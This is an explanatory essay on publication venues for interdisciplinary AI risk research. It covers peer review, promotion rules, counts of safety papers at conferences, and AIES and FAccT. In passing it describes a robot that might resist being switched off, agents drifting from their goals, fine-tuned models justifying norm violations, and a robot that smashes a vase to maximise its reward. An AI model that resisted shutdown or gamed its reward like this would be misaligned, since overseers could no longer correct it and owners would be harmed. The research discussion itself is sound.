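# Where to publish interdisciplinary research on AI risk, and what the lack of a recognised venue has cost

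## What a publication venue does for a paper and its author

Interdisciplinary research on AI risk studies how artificial intelligence could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and it requires the methods of at least two disciplines. The harm might come from criminals who use a chatbot to help them attack a power grid, or from an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Computer scientists can measure what a system does in tests, lawyers can assess whether its developer should pay for the damage, and philosophers can examine what it means to credit a machine with an ability or a goal. Academic journals and conferences mostly serve one discipline each and draw their reviewers from it, so a paper that draws on all three has no obvious venue.

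Many AI risk researchers have posted their work online instead of publishing it in a venue, meaning any outlet that selects and publishes research, such as a journal, conference, workshop or law review. What they lose by doing so depends on what a venue would have given them.

### Four jobs and a credential

Henry Oldenburg, a secretary of the Royal Society of London, founded the journal *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Investigators wanted proof of priority before they would share a discovery, so Oldenburg recorded each author's name and the date of the manuscript. The Society's council read the submissions and approved a selection. The monthly issues carried the findings to readers elsewhere and built up a record that later readers could consult.

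A venue still dates a claim, certifies it, spreads it and preserves it. In *Rethinking Scholarly Communication* (2004), Van de Sompel, Payette and colleagues call these functions registration, certification, awareness and archiving, and follow Roosendaal and Geurts's earlier analysis in adding a fifth, reward. Publications are credentials that committees can count when they hire, promote or award grants.

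Certification works through peer review, the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a venue accepts it. An editor reads the submission first and can reject it without sending it to reviewers, often because the topic is outside the venue's scope. This is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor picks two or more researchers who know the subject, and they judge whether the work is new, the method is sound and the evidence supports the conclusions. They seldom repeat the experiments, so their approval does not prove that a result is right. But it does give a judge or civil servant who cannot follow the mathematics some evidence that competent researchers have examined the paper.

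A journal supplies all of this together, but the parts can come from different places. Van de Sompel and colleagues gave the example of arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before peer review or without it. ArXiv gives each paper a date, distributes it free of charge and keeps copies on mirror sites. Volunteers and a system of endorsements filter the submissions lightly. But in 2004 they knew of no formal credit that rewarded authors for posting a paper there, or for citations to one. An author without a venue can therefore still establish a date and find readers, but will find it much harder to get certification and the credential.

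Publications count towards academic promotion. In *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025) analysed 532 policies on promotion to full professor, from universities and government agencies in 121 countries. By their weighted estimates, 97% of policies assess research outputs, 92% use some quantitative measure of them and 61% consider the number of publications. Since 77% use qualitative judgement, most do not rely on numbers alone.

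Academics believe that the number of their publications matters most in reviews for promotion and tenure (a permanent appointment). For *Why we publish where we do*, Niles, Schimanski and colleagues (2020) surveyed 338 academics at 55 American and Canadian institutions about what counts in these reviews. On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents gave the total number of publications 5.40, publications per year 5.29 and the name recognition of the journals 4.83. Only 22% of those invited replied, and their beliefs may not match what committees do, but authors act on these beliefs when they choose where to submit.

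### What counts in each discipline

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. In *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) advise universities on behalf of the Computing Research Association to treat rigorously reviewed conferences as the field's primary venue, equal or preferable to journals. Acceptance rates at these conferences can fall below 20%. The association presumably gives this advice because some university committees do not know how much conference papers count in computing.

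Philosophy departments differ in how they weigh journal articles and books. Arizona State University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines for Philosophy* (2024) set no fixed number but advise candidates to aim for at least six publications, some of them in highly regarded peer-reviewed journals, and note that a monograph is not the norm before tenure. They treat a conference talk as evidence of recognition, but a paper still under review only as evidence that the candidate is keeping up a line of research. American University's *Philosophy and Religion TPR Guidelines* (2023), which also cover religious studies, describe a refereed book as the usual format and journal articles as "also important".

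Law schools count articles in law reviews, the journals of legal scholarship, toward promotion and tenure. In the United States, students edit most of these journals. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Section IV.B*, its rules on promotion and tenure, requires the equivalent of at least two articles in established law journals or in peer-reviewed journals of other disciplines. White papers, legal briefs and testimony to legislatures can supplement those articles but cannot replace them.

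Even in a school of public policy, a report that a ministry reads may not count in place of an academic publication. The Evans School's *Criteria for Tenure, Promotion, and Reappointment for Tenure Track Faculty* (2026), from the University of Washington, take testimony and policy reports into account but rule out substituting them for academic publications. American University's *Department of Public Administration and Policy Promotion and Tenure Guidelines* are a little more generous. Their list of outlets starts with refereed journal articles and also includes refereed reports and working papers from respected institutions.

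These are the rules of single institutions, and others will differ, but they show why co-authors can want to publish the same paper in different places. Suppose a computer scientist and a law professor at Lewis & Clark write a paper together. The computer scientist would get a first-rate publication if it appeared in the proceedings of a good conference. The law professor would have to persuade colleagues that it was equivalent to a journal article, because the school's list of equivalents includes treatises, book chapters and symposium contributions but not conference proceedings. A law review would suit the law professor, but the computer scientist would then have to justify the publication to colleagues.

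### Archival status and the rule against double submission

The co-authors cannot solve their problem by publishing the paper twice, because archival publication creates the permanent version of record and normally rules out publishing the same paper at another archival venue. Journals are archival, and so are conferences that publish proceedings. The organisers of a non-archival workshop review and present papers but issue no formal proceedings, so the authors can still publish elsewhere.

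The rule against publishing the same work twice also covers papers still under review. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of computing's research, gives its reasons in *Prior Publication and Simultaneous Submissions*. Duplicate submissions can lead to a copyright dispute between two publications, and both spend resources on the same work. Duplicate papers also take space from other authors and confuse citations. An editor can reject a paper that breaks the rule and ban an author who breaks it repeatedly. A revised version of a published paper may qualify as new, generally if at least 25% of its material is new and the author discloses the earlier paper.

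ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, applied the same rule in its 2026 call for papers but exempted work from workshops without published proceedings. ICML also lets authors post preprints, and an arXiv posting does not count as a publication under ACM's *Policy on Authorship*. American law reviews are the main exception to the ban on parallel submission, since authors routinely send an article to many of them at once.

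Authors who cannot tell whether their paper belongs in a philosophy journal or at a machine learning conference have to try one after the other, and each rejection can delay publication by months.

### Four kinds of paper

How hard the guess is depends on the paper. Much writing on AI risk falls into four kinds.

A conceptual argument clarifies an idea or works out what follows from it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) examine the concept of a capability, which developers and regulators use daily. Testing models for capabilities has become a subfield of machine learning, supported by government grants.

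The formal theory of agents uses mathematics to derive how an idealised decision-maker would behave. In a well-known model, the off-switch game, a robot is unsure of an action's value *U* to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human knows *U* and permits the action only when *U* is positive, deferring has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)]. The better of the other two options is worth max(E[*U*], 0), which is never greater, so the robot has no reason to resist the switch. The proof takes a few lines, and any dispute is about the assumptions, such as a human who never errs, and about whether trained systems resemble the robot.

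Governance proposals recommend a law, a standard or an institution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes adapting other dangerous industries' methods for transparency, governance and liability. It concedes that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, acts only after harm and needs regulation alongside it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) refers to its author's earlier argument that AI developers alone should bear strict, limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

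A strategic forecast estimates how AI and the competition over it will develop, and recommends a response. Its evidence combines trends, expert judgement and historical comparison. Reviewers have no standard way to assess that combination, and they must judge the paper before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

Conceptual arguments, governance proposals and forecasts often contain no new experiment or theorem. Machine learning researchers call such works position papers, meaning papers that argue for a view or a course of action. ICML reviews position papers separately from the ordinary research papers in its main track.

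### A liability paper before three reviewers

A hypothetical governance proposal that draws on all these literatures would require every developer of a large AI model to run a test before release, with 200 tasks that measure how well the model can break into computer networks. If the model completes 60% or more, the developer is strictly liable for any catastrophe to which the model contributes, meaning it must pay whether or not it was careless. Below 60%, ordinary negligence law applies, and a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

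A machine learning reviewer would look for data on the test and find none. ICML's criteria call for claims "supported by reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", and the threshold is supported by neither. If the 200 tasks are an independent sample, a model that would succeed on 60% of all tasks of this sort will score between about 53% and 67% in nineteen out of twenty such tests. Chance therefore decides which law applies to a model near the threshold. Better prompts, extra software tools or a little more training could raise the score well past that range, and a developer who wanted a low score could leave them out. The reviewer would want the authors to run the test on several models, vary the conditions and check whether the scores predict success against real networks.

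The tort lawyer would accept the test but ask why liability should be strict at all. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article of roughly ninety pages in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the better basis, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. A paper that proposes strict liability has to answer that argument and deal with products liability, the separate body of law on defective goods. It must also explain how a court would establish causation when the attackers used several tools and might have succeeded without the model, and what happens when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. Ramakrishnan also expects the prospect of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The invented scheme would make that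 worse, because a thorough test triggers the heavier liability.

A philosopher would first question the word "capability". On one familiar analysis, a person who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. It is unclear what counts as trying for a language model, so a failed task might show a lack of ability or just an unsuitable prompt. The paper's rule bases the heavier burden on what a model could do, however careful its maker was, and a philosopher would also ask why it is fair for a blameless firm to bear that burden when someone else committed the crime.

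Each of these readers could think the proposal worth having and still advise against accepting it. Each knows that the part of the paper from their own field is thin, and has to take the other parts on trust. The editor therefore hears about the faults from experts, but nobody can vouch for the merit of the combination. A conference that accepts fewer than one paper in five has little reason to take the risk. The authors cannot easily fix the paper either, because the reviewers want different additions and ICML allows eight pages for the main text.

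Some of the objections may be right. If the scheme would lead developers to test less, it fails, and a joint panel of reviewers from all three fields should reject it too. But the panel could better distinguish that objection from the ones that can wait. A court may not need a theory of ability if the test predicts damage well enough, but the philosopher cannot judge how well it predicts, and the machine learning reviewer does not know what a court needs.

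The authors could instead write three papers, one for each field, but each would need something new to specialists in that field. An experiment on the test's reliability might qualify. The legal paper would cover negligence and strict liability, which Ramakrishnan and others have already discussed at length, and the philosophical paper would cover abilities, on which there is already a large literature. None of the three would have room to defend the new idea, which was to choose the liability rule based on a test result.

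## Where AI safety and governance papers have been accepted, by the numbers

The big conferences publish a substantial amount of technical work on AI safety, and its share has grown. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers by subject, all accepted for the main tracks of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences, found the steepest growth in safety and robustness topics.

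But few of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers deal with policy, forecasting or the theory of agents, so the claim may still be true of interdisciplinary work.

### What counted as a safety paper

Seven of the ten conferences cover machine learning, AI in general or natural language processing. They include ICML, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Silva and Oduro call these seven the mainstream venues. The other three are small conferences on ethics and society: the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and EAAMO, which is about equity and access in algorithms.

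Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with racial harm, especially to Black communities, so they took their definition of safety from the leading AI developers' risk policies and the field's own research agendas. They classed a paper as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They put papers on the reliability of narrower systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate class, and counted papers on discrimination, privacy and accountability as ethics. Each paper could belong to only one class, so a paper on liability for AI catastrophes might count as safety or ethics, but not both.

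The definition counts a study of a toy model's inner workings as safety research if it yields general insight into how models reason, even if the paper never mentions a danger.

A language model screened the title and abstract of every paper and selected 3,172 candidates for the safety class. A second version of the same model, with much longer instructions, then assessed how central safety was to each candidate and removed those where it was a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

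To check the results, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat both steps on samples. The two models agreed on which papers to keep in 98% of cases at the first step, and on which to confirm in 85% of cases at the second. Because most candidates pass the second step, the models would often agree there by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for the second step, although another measure that is less affected when most items fall into one category gave 0.79.

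One author then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's own model in 29 of 34 cases at the confirmation step. At the first step the author agreed with it in only 12 of 30, and every mistake was a paper the model should have dropped. No one else checked these abstracts, and the check could not detect papers that both models misclassified in the same way.

Errors of this size are too small to explain a rise from 34 papers to 1,282. The counts for small categories are less reliable. The models agreed on the broad subject group for 85% of the papers, and the human check did not cover those labels, so a count of 20 or 30 papers could easily be off by several.

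### Few papers on policy, forecasting or agent theory

Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Silva and Oduro found 37 papers on agent foundations, their name for the formal theory of agents, and 28 on technical governance and policy, including one on the welfare of AI systems. They classed another 183 papers on governance and law as ethics.

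Their categories roughly match the four kinds of writing on AI risk that often need more than one discipline.

| Kind of paper | Closest category | Class | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Normative and philosophical foundations | Ethics | 313 |
| Formal theory of agents | Agent foundations | Safety | 37 |
| Governance proposal | Policy and governance | Safety | 21 |
| Governance proposal | Regulation and standards | Ethics | 140 |
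| Strategic forecast | Strategy and forecasting | Safety | 6 |

The two ethics categories cover every moral and legal question about AI, and probably only a minority of their papers concern catastrophes. The conferences accepted just six papers on strategy and forecasting in six years.

Agent foundations papers fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Their number hardly changed, from about six to about eight, while safety research grew 38-fold and the conferences nearly tripled in size.

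Almost 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test). Since 2023 the conferences have evidently been willing to accept papers about dangerous AI that report measurements. But few papers cover some of the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe. Scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrusted models, and biological risk together account for another 28 papers.

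### Ethics conferences accept about the same share of safety papers

Silva and Oduro report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at mainstream venues and only 63 at the three ethics venues, which they say "safety research barely enters". The ethics venues published only 1,708 of the 69,290 accepted papers, or 2.5%. If safety papers were spread evenly over all accepted papers, these venues would have about 54, so the 63 they published don't suggest that they turn such papers away.

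| Venues and years | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics venues, 2020–2025 | 63 | 1,708 | 3.7% |
| Mainstream venues, 2020–2025 | 2,119 | 67,582 | 3.1% |
| Ethics venues, 2025 only | 27 | 459 | 5.9% |
| Mainstream venues, 2025 only | 1,255 | 19,701 | 6.4% |

The mainstream conferences accepted far more safety papers than the ethics venues mostly because they accept more papers overall. From 2020 to 2024, safety papers made up a larger share at the ethics venues (36 of 1,249, or 2.9%) than at the mainstream conferences (864 of 47,881, or 1.8%). In 2025 the mainstream conferences had a slightly higher share, but the ethics venues had only 459 papers, so chance alone could have put their share anywhere from about 4% to 8%.

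The same calculation gives a very different result for ethics papers, which make up about 85% of what the ethics venues accept and 4% of what the mainstream venues accept. Venue size can't explain a difference this large. Governance papers follow the same pattern. Silva and Oduro note that machine learning conferences rarely publish ethics papers on governance, participation or accountability, while FAccT and AIES publish many.

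These are shares of accepted papers, so they do not measure an author's chance of acceptance. A conference that accepted 27 safety papers would have the same share whether it had received 30 or 300.

### Who writes with whom

A paper that combines fields usually needs authors from more than one of them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers write together. They selected 6,442 papers mainly about safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists to label each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed. They then mapped the network of co-authors and found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community.

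That figure probably describes only part of the network. About half of its 4,564 authors are mixed, meaning their papers contain terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are to others in the same group, which gives exactly 83.1% overall if links to mixed authors are excluded. So the division is real among specialists, but many authors in the network are mixed.

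Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the communities is fragile. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the bridging connections, although their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few very well-connected authors rather than from the divide between the fields.

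Their 609 mixed papers, 9.5% of the total, are the best place to look for interdisciplinary AI risk research. "AI governance" is on the ethics list and "existential risk" is on the safety list, so a paper about regulating existential risk would be mixed. But so would many papers that have nothing to do with catastrophe, such as one on algorithmic fairness and robustness.

The size of the field depends heavily on who defines it. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and uncertainty in safety. When Silva and Oduro looked up Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own data, they found that their first screen had classed only 27% of them as safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) applies the term "AI governance research" to 1,178 papers on technical and applied safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. Many of these would not count as governance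 in a law school. Roytburg and Miller also had no papers from NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, the year with by far the most safety papers.

### Work that appears outside the conferences

Silva and Oduro left out journals (including law reviews), workshops, preprints and company reports, where much governance research would be. A law professor whose school counts journal articles but not conference proceedings has little reason to submit to NeurIPS. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a literature review, found 12 relevant articles in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review* and seven in *Government Information Quarterly*. Such reviews also cover AI in schools and hospitals, so their counts are a poor measure of work on catastrophic risk, but they do show that governance papers are published in places a survey of conferences will miss.

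Conference counts also miss experimental work. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks, 36% of which exist only as arXiv preprints. Benchmarks suit machine learning conferences, so the preprint-only share could be higher for forecasts and conceptual arguments.

For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases for work up to 2019 and found too few papers on AI governance to rank the journals that published them. They wrote that a lot of interesting research appeared only as preprints or in blogs, where other researchers were more likely to miss it and reinvent the ideas. Some organisations kept most of their work private, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that at the time worked mainly on the theory of advanced AI and withheld its research for security reasons.

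### Rejected, never submitted or never written

The conferences published only six papers on strategy and forecasting. Reviewers may have rejected many more, authors may have sent their work elsewhere or posted it online, or hardly anyone may have written such papers.

We can't tell from the number of acceptances whether few forecasts were submitted or many were rejected. If the conferences accepted 30% of forecasts, a typical acceptance rate for ICLR, then six acceptances would mean that only about 20 were submitted in six years. If 200 were submitted, the acceptance rate was 3%, and either the reviewers were hostile to forecasts or the forecasts were poor.

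These causes of absence need different remedies, and some need none. Reviewers with broader training could accept good papers that conferences now reject, but they would not help a subject that few people work on. A legal article published in a good law review did not also need to appear at NeurIPS, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have withheld most of its work whatever reviewers thought of it.

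The three causes are also hard to separate because researchers who expect rejection may not submit. Some may stop submitting after seeing colleagues' papers rejected, and a doctoral student who expects no credit for a forecast may work on interpretability instead. In that case, the lack of a suitable venue would suppress research without any recorded rejections.

### The search for rejections by topic

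Measuring how often reviewers reject AI safety and governance papers requires submissions and decisions broken down by topic, which conferences seldom publish. According to *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), program chairs sometimes announce the acceptance rate of each area when a conference opens. AAAI, one of the seven mainstream conferences, has a special track on AI alignment. AAAI (2025) devoted a 586-page issue of its proceedings to the track, but the preface does not give the number of submissions. In the following year's preface, AAAI (2026) reported nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track and named the three largest research areas, but gave no acceptance rates by topic.

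ICLR is the most useful exception, because it makes rejected papers and their reviews public. In its retrospective on the year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) gave only totals: 19,525 submissions, 5,355 accepted and 5,042 withdrawn. But outsiders can sort the papers by topic. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) did so for 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%, ranging from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a method of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Topic helped to predict the decision even among papers with the same reviewer scores. This does not prove that any topic is treated unfairly, because the scores may not capture every difference in quality.

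ICLR's nearest official category to AI risk in 2024 was "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", with 535 papers according to *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). Xu and colleagues list it among the three most disadvantaged areas, but caution that its vague definition may be partly responsible. Their finding is hard to reconcile with *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), which gives the category an acceptance rate of 30%, about average for the conference that year and close to optimisation (31%) and robotics (32%). Even an agreed figure would be of limited use, because the category combines papers on biased hiring software with papers on loss of control.

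Other conferences release less review data. At NeurIPS, authors decide whether to make the reviews of a rejected paper public, and few do. Of roughly 15,650 submissions in 2024, Xu and colleagues found public reviews for 4,562 accepted papers but only 268 rejected ones, so they gave up on a comparison.

Position papers would be a natural form for forecasts. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) found 191 position papers with public reviews, 78 of them rejected. Only four of the 191 mainly made predictions about the field's direction. This suggests that few forecasts reached reviewers, even in tracks that invited arguments. However, withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are not public, and forecasts may be common among them.

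Someone could apply Silva and Oduro's categories to ICLR's rejected papers and count those on governance, strategy and agent theory. That would settle the question for ICLR, at least for the papers submitted there.

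## Submitting to the AI, Ethics, and Society conference and similar meetings

Authors who need a computer scientist, a philosopher and a lawyer to judge their paper are most likely to find all three at AIES. Two computing societies, ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded the conference because they thought no single discipline could handle the social problems AI was raising. The first conference's website, *AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists value alignment (making AI systems pursue what people actually want), biased data, regulation and lost jobs. The founders wrote there that only a "multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort" could find the best ways to address these problems.

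The first call for papers, *New Conference* (2017), from ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" among its topics. Each main subject had its own programme chair: Francesca Rossi of IBM for AI, the economist Jason Furman for jobs, and Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, for philosophy. Gary Marchant later joined as the chair for law. The meeting, held in New Orleans in February 2018, sold out with over 300 people registered, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

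### How AIES selects papers

The rules have changed little in recent years. AIES's *Call for Papers* (2025) allows ten two-column pages, including figures, plus unlimited references. Authors and reviewers are anonymous, and the organisers reject papers in the wrong format without review. Authors may post a preprint but must not cite it in the submission, and they may use a language model to polish their text but not to write it. In 2026 the deadline was 21 May and decisions came on 16 July, so a rejected author lost about eight weeks.

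AIES listed "Governance, regulation, control, safety, and security of AI" as a topic in 2025. For the *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), the organisers kept it and added "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems", where scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. But they especially encouraged papers grounded in real deployments and institutions, and such papers are harder to write about systems that nobody has built.

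The programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy. Neither call promises an author a reviewer from each field, so the liability paper described earlier could still go to three computer scientists. The chairs do have many more people to choose from than they once did. The committee grew from 44 members in 2018 to 690 in 2025, while the number of submissions per member fell from 3.7 to 1.1. For 2026 the organisers invited researchers to nominate themselves, for instance through a message to the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, AoIR's *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*

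A few committee members know the literature on catastrophic risk well. *AIES-24 Preface* (Das and Green, 2024) lists 219 reviewers, including David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on existential risk, and Alan Chan, who studies the governance of AI agents. It also lists the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the law professor Daniel Ho.

Unusually, AIES publishes its acceptance figures for every year in *The Program Guide* (2025). The last column below gives the number of papers in the proceedings, taken from Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences.

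| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Papers in proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% | |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% | |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% | 68 |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% | 109 |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% | 105 |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% | 97 |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% | 150 |
| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% | 238 |

The two counts differ most in 2022 and 2023, possibly because the proceedings for those years also contain student papers. By either count, AIES more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The conference chairs called the 2025 selection the most competitive to date, but the acceptance rate was lower in 2023. Submissions have tripled since 2022, but the acceptance rate has stayed at roughly one in three.

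ACM published the proceedings at first, and AAAI Press has published them since 2024. The 2025 volume has nearly 3,000 pages in three issues, according to AAAI's *Archives*.

### The one-page abstract

Since its first call, AIES has had a publishing option meant for philosophers and lawyers. Authors can choose to publish only a one-page abstract of an accepted paper in the proceedings, with a link to the full text that must work for at least two years. The organisers say they offer it because some journals will not consider results that have already appeared in conference proceedings. Reviewers judge these papers in the same way as other submissions. A paper submitted under this option can also be under review at a journal at the same time, which the usual rule against double submission would forbid.

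This helps an author who needs a journal article, but a joint paper has only one archival status. If the computer scientist and the law professor from the earlier example choose the abstract, the professor can still place the article in a law review, but the computer scientist gets only one page in the proceedings. If they publish in full, the computer scientist gets a conference paper, but the professor gets a publication that isn't on the law school's list of equivalents. They still have to decide whose career the paper will serve, but they can wait until it has been accepted.

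### Risk papers that got in

The early conferences accepted work on long-term and extreme risks from philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race between countries or companies from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety even if their rivals are not racing, and a real winner could gain dangerous power over everyone else. The paper reports no experiment, so a machine learning reviewer would have had little to check.

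Two papers from 2020 proposed or assessed institutions. *The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, recommends that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. The promise should cost a company little if made early, while such profits are improbable, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider how to make it legally binding. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, uses the history of other international regimes to compare a single international body for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones. A central body has more political power and avoids duplicated work, but it can be slow and brittle, and strict rules may put countries off joining. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse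 than fragmentation.

More recent risk papers tend to study systems and companies that already exist. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave AI agents a goal and exposed them to competing objectives over a long task. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some degree. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan borrowed methods from accident investigation and proposed that developers keep activity logs and other records, so that investigators can tell whether an incident came from the system's training, its surroundings or an error in its reasoning.

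*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scores 16 companies on promises they made to the American government. The companies earned a little over half the available points on average, and they did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

A 2026 paper described in TUM's *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference* combines ethics with a training experiment. Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of people breaking social norms, then gave them high-conflict dilemmas. The models moved away from their usual safe behaviour and gave reasons for breaking the norms. The result matters for alignment because developers often use datasets of moral judgements to teach models how to behave.

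### How law and economics contributed to an alignment paper

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) is a good example of a paper that needed more than one discipline. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who had helped develop the off-switch game, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics.

The problem came from computer science. A designer gives a robot a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, but the formula leaves something out. In an invented example, a robot earns one point for each box it carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. In an hour, it can carry ten boxes by going through the vase or nine by going around it. The formula doesn't account for the vase, so the robot goes through it to earn the extra point. If the vase is worth as much to the owner as 50 boxes, this leaves the owner with a value of 10 − 50 =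 −40, whereas going around would have given the owner 9.

Economists had studied almost the same problem in employment. No contract can list everything an employer cares about, and some of it cannot be measured. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't, a higher bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. The employer may therefore do better with a smaller bonus, or none. Similarly, designers have reason not to push a system hard towards the part of a goal that is easy to score.

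The paper's main idea comes from law. A human mover paid by the box would go around the vase even though the contract does not mention it. Courts read unstated terms into contracts, and custom and ordinary decency fill many gaps before anyone goes to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should try to write better reward functions and also work out how to build systems that, like the mover, can use a community's norms and institutions to interpret an incomplete instruction.

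This paper offers a research agenda, without a working system or a new theorem, and its value depends on its comparison of reward functions with contracts. An economist could confirm that it states the contracting results correctly, and a computer scientist could say whether reward functions fail in the same way as contracts. The most important difference is that a worker already understands the norms and usually has some reason to respect them, while a robot might lack both. Reviewers from only one field could easily miss either the parallel or where it fails.

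### More safety research, fewer papers about catastrophe

By Silva and Oduro's count, the share of safety papers at the ethics conferences has risen, but much of that research is technical and never mentions catastrophe.

Papers that argue directly about extreme outcomes seem to have become rarer at AIES. At least four of the 71 papers accepted in 2020 did so or came close: the papers on the Windfall Clause and centralised governance, one on exploring AI futures through role play, and one on whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it. At the same rate, the 2025 conference would have had about 13 such papers. No title in that year's programme contains "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence".

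Titles are a crude measure. The paper on agent incidents, for instance, covers training data about chemical and biological weapons, which is not clear from its title. Part of the change also comes from the subject itself, because by 2025 researchers could test agents they could only speculate about in 2018.

### FAccT

FAccT also began in 2018 and is about the same size as AIES, with 835 papers from 2020 to 2025 against 767. Its reviewing is also anonymous, ACM publishes the proceedings, and authors can choose a non-archival abstract. It differs from AIES in subject, having grown out of research on harm from existing systems, such as face recognition that works badly on darker skin. Its best-known authors include some of the strongest critics of the catastrophic-risk framing.

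Timnit Gebru and three co-authors presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models, at FAccT in 2021. When an open letter called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, they replied that it focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the harm companies were already causing. Gebru and Émile Torres went further in 2024 and traced much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics. Silva and Oduro accept that account and argue that the usual definition of safety treats harm to Black people as mere bias, no matter how severe it is.

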